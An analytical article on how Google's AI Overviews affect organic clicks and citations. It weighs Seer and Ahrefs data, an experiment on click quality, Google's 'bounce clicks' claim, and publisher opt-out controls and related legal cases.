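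Seer also found that appearances by cited brands on informational searches rose from 15.8 million in September 2025 to 33.1 million in October, while clicks stayed at about 400,000. Seer suggests that brands may have earned citations on more searches. If so, the new citations brought almost no additional visits.

In the 2026 update, the organic click-through rate on searches with an overview rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026, still below the 3.2% of January 2025. Two months of data are not enough to establish a trend, and the rate on searches without an overview also rose, from 3.2% to 3.8%, so some of the recovery may have nothing to do with overviews. Seer also labelled each search by its most recent results page and applied that label to every earlier month, so some searches counted as having an overview may not have had one at the time.

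A better test would remove one site's citations and change nothing else. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, describes a site that came close to this by opting out of Google's AI features. The site's estimate of 21% includes AI Mode as well as overviews. Clicks on its regular listings may also have risen after it opted out. If they did, some readers who had used the citations would have found the site anyway, and the net value of being cited was below 21% of its clicks. An estimate from one site is weak evidence about others.

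### Google's position on click quality

Google says that overviews mostly remove visits of little value. Reid wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (August 2025) that total organic clicks from Google had been "relatively stable" over the previous year and that "quality clicks", where the user doesn't quickly go back, had risen slightly. In April 2026 she told Bloomberg that overviews reduce "bounce clicks", where someone opens a page for one fact and leaves. Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes “Bounce Clicks” Explanation For AI Overview Traffic Loss* noted that she gave no supporting data either time.

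Agarwal and Sen tested this claim in the June revision of their experiment by comparing how often people in each group used the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None of these measures differed meaningfully between the groups. A large difference in quality should have been visible, because the clicks that overviews prevent made up about 40% of all clicks in the group that didn't see overviews. If those clicks had been 25 percentage points more likely to bounce than the others, that group's bounce rate would have been 10 points higher than the other group's.

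Reid's claim about total clicks is harder to test. She argues that overviews lead people to search more, which could offset fewer clicks per search. In the experiment, hiding overviews made no significant difference to the number of searches, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more, on an average of 98 over two weeks. Two weeks is also too short to capture a change in habits. Reid also says that traffic has shifted between sites, such as towards forums and videos, so total clicks could be stable even if news publishers have lost many of theirs. Search Engine Journal cites Chartbeat data in which publishers' traffic from Google Search fell by about a third.

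When Google added clicks to Search Console's AI reports in December 2026, it said that half of the sites that appear in AI features daily get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall (Wilson-Beales, 2026, *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*). Most of the sites Wilson-Beales checked did not get a higher rate, though he warns that they are not a fair sample. He also notes that the reports can't show how many visits AI features have displaced. A citation could have a high click-through rate on a page where overall clicks have fallen by 40%.

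### The chance that a top-ten page gets cited

The fall from 76% to 38% is easy to read as a fall in the value of ranking. But a site owner needs to know how likely an overview is to cite a ranked page, which, as the medical data showed, can differ a lot from the share of citations that rank. The two can also move separately over time, as in this invented example of one search at two dates:

| | Earlier | Later |
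|---|---|---|
| Pages the overview cites | 4 | 8 |
| Of these, in the top ten | 3 | 3 |
| Of these, in positions 11 to 100 | 1 | 5 |
| Top-ten share | 75% | 38% |
| Chance of a citation for a top-ten page | 3 in 10 (30%) | 3 in 10 (30%) |
| Chance of a citation for a page in positions 11 to 100 | 1 in 90 (1.1%) | 5 in 90 (5.6%) |

The top-ten share halves, but a page in the top ten is exactly as likely to be cited as before. Lower-ranked pages have a better chance than they used to, so the advantage of ranking has shrunk from 27 times to about 5 times. In general:

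chance for a top-ten page = top-ten share × citations per overview / 10

By this formula, the chance was at least 14% in the first Ahrefs study and about 17% in the second. The chance may still have fallen between the two studies, as it did for the top-ranked page in seoClarity's 2025 data.

Neither version of the chance proves that a page would be cited more often if it ranked higher, since a thorough page on a trusted site may rank well and be cited for the same reasons. However, Google says it passes extracts from its ranked results to the model, so ranking probably does contribute.

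### Advice based on the 38%

Marketers have taken the 38% figure as a reason to cover more sub-topics, publish videos and worry less about the ranking for any single search. The evidence for each differs, and much of it comes from companies that sell something related.

The case for covering sub-topics is based on query fan-out, mainly Surfer's correlation between ranking for sub-queries and earning citations. Surfer and Ahrefs both sell AI search tools, but neither has published a trial that added sub-topics to some pages and compared their citations with those of similar, unchanged pages. Answering readers' related questions is still sensible because it may help a page rank for those searches too.

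The argument for video rests on YouTube's large share of citations. Like the top-ten share, it doesn't indicate how likely any one page or video is to be cited. YouTube has so many videos that it could remain the most-cited site even if almost none of them were cited. A click on a cited video also leads to YouTube rather than the publisher's own site, where the publisher could sell a subscription or show its own ads. Video may suit a subject such as lawn repair for other reasons, but the citation data alone don't justify the cost.

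The advice to worry less about rankings has the weakest support. In the experiment, the first organic result received 12 clicks per 100 searches even with an overview above it, while the average citation received at most about one. On the 58% of searches without an overview, a ranking was worth as many visits as before. It is more defensible to advise sites not to judge their visibility by their position for one search, because that position predicts visits less well than it did.

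In 2025, Seer advised treating citations as a "competitive moat", and it offers AI answer tracking to clients. Ahrefs likewise ends its press release on the 58% figure by recommending its own tool for monitoring overviews. Site owners can now check some of this for free in Search Console by comparing clicks from AI features with their other clicks.

### What publishers can control

Until 2026, publishers could stay out of AI Overviews by blocking Google from showing extracts of their pages, but this also removed the extracts from their ordinary search results. In June 2026, Google introduced a separate opt-out in Search Console, starting in the United Kingdom. The country's Competition and Markets Authority suggested that this would strengthen publishers' position in negotiating content deals, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out* (2026). Google planned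 to test the controls there before offering them globally. In August, *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) described the rollout as still under way.

Schwartz (2026) explains in *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice* that a setting for one part of a site can override the setting for the whole site. A publisher could therefore try the opt-out on one section first.

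Sites that opt out may lose more than citations. Google has started to place Top Stories, its row of news articles, inside some overviews, and Southern (2026) warned in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* that sites that opt out may lose their place in that row.

The larger problem for a single publisher is that Google can still write the overview from other sites' pages. In the experiment, the first organic result got 23 clicks per 100 searches instead of 12 only when the whole overview disappeared. A publisher that opts out alone gives up its citation but still has an overview above its link. Agarwal and Sen therefore argue that opt-outs may not restore traffic, and suggest that Google could make source links much more prominent. They also consider payment for content, but note that it would not replace the subscribers and regular readers that visits can bring.

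Publishers have so far had little success in the American courts. In September 2025 the judge in the search antitrust case declined to order Google to let publishers opt out of its AI products, because no publisher had testified. Radsch (2026) argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the experiment now supplies the missing evidence. It came too late for that case, but in Radsch's view it can still inform the competition authorities in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Brazil and India that are examining Google's AI search.
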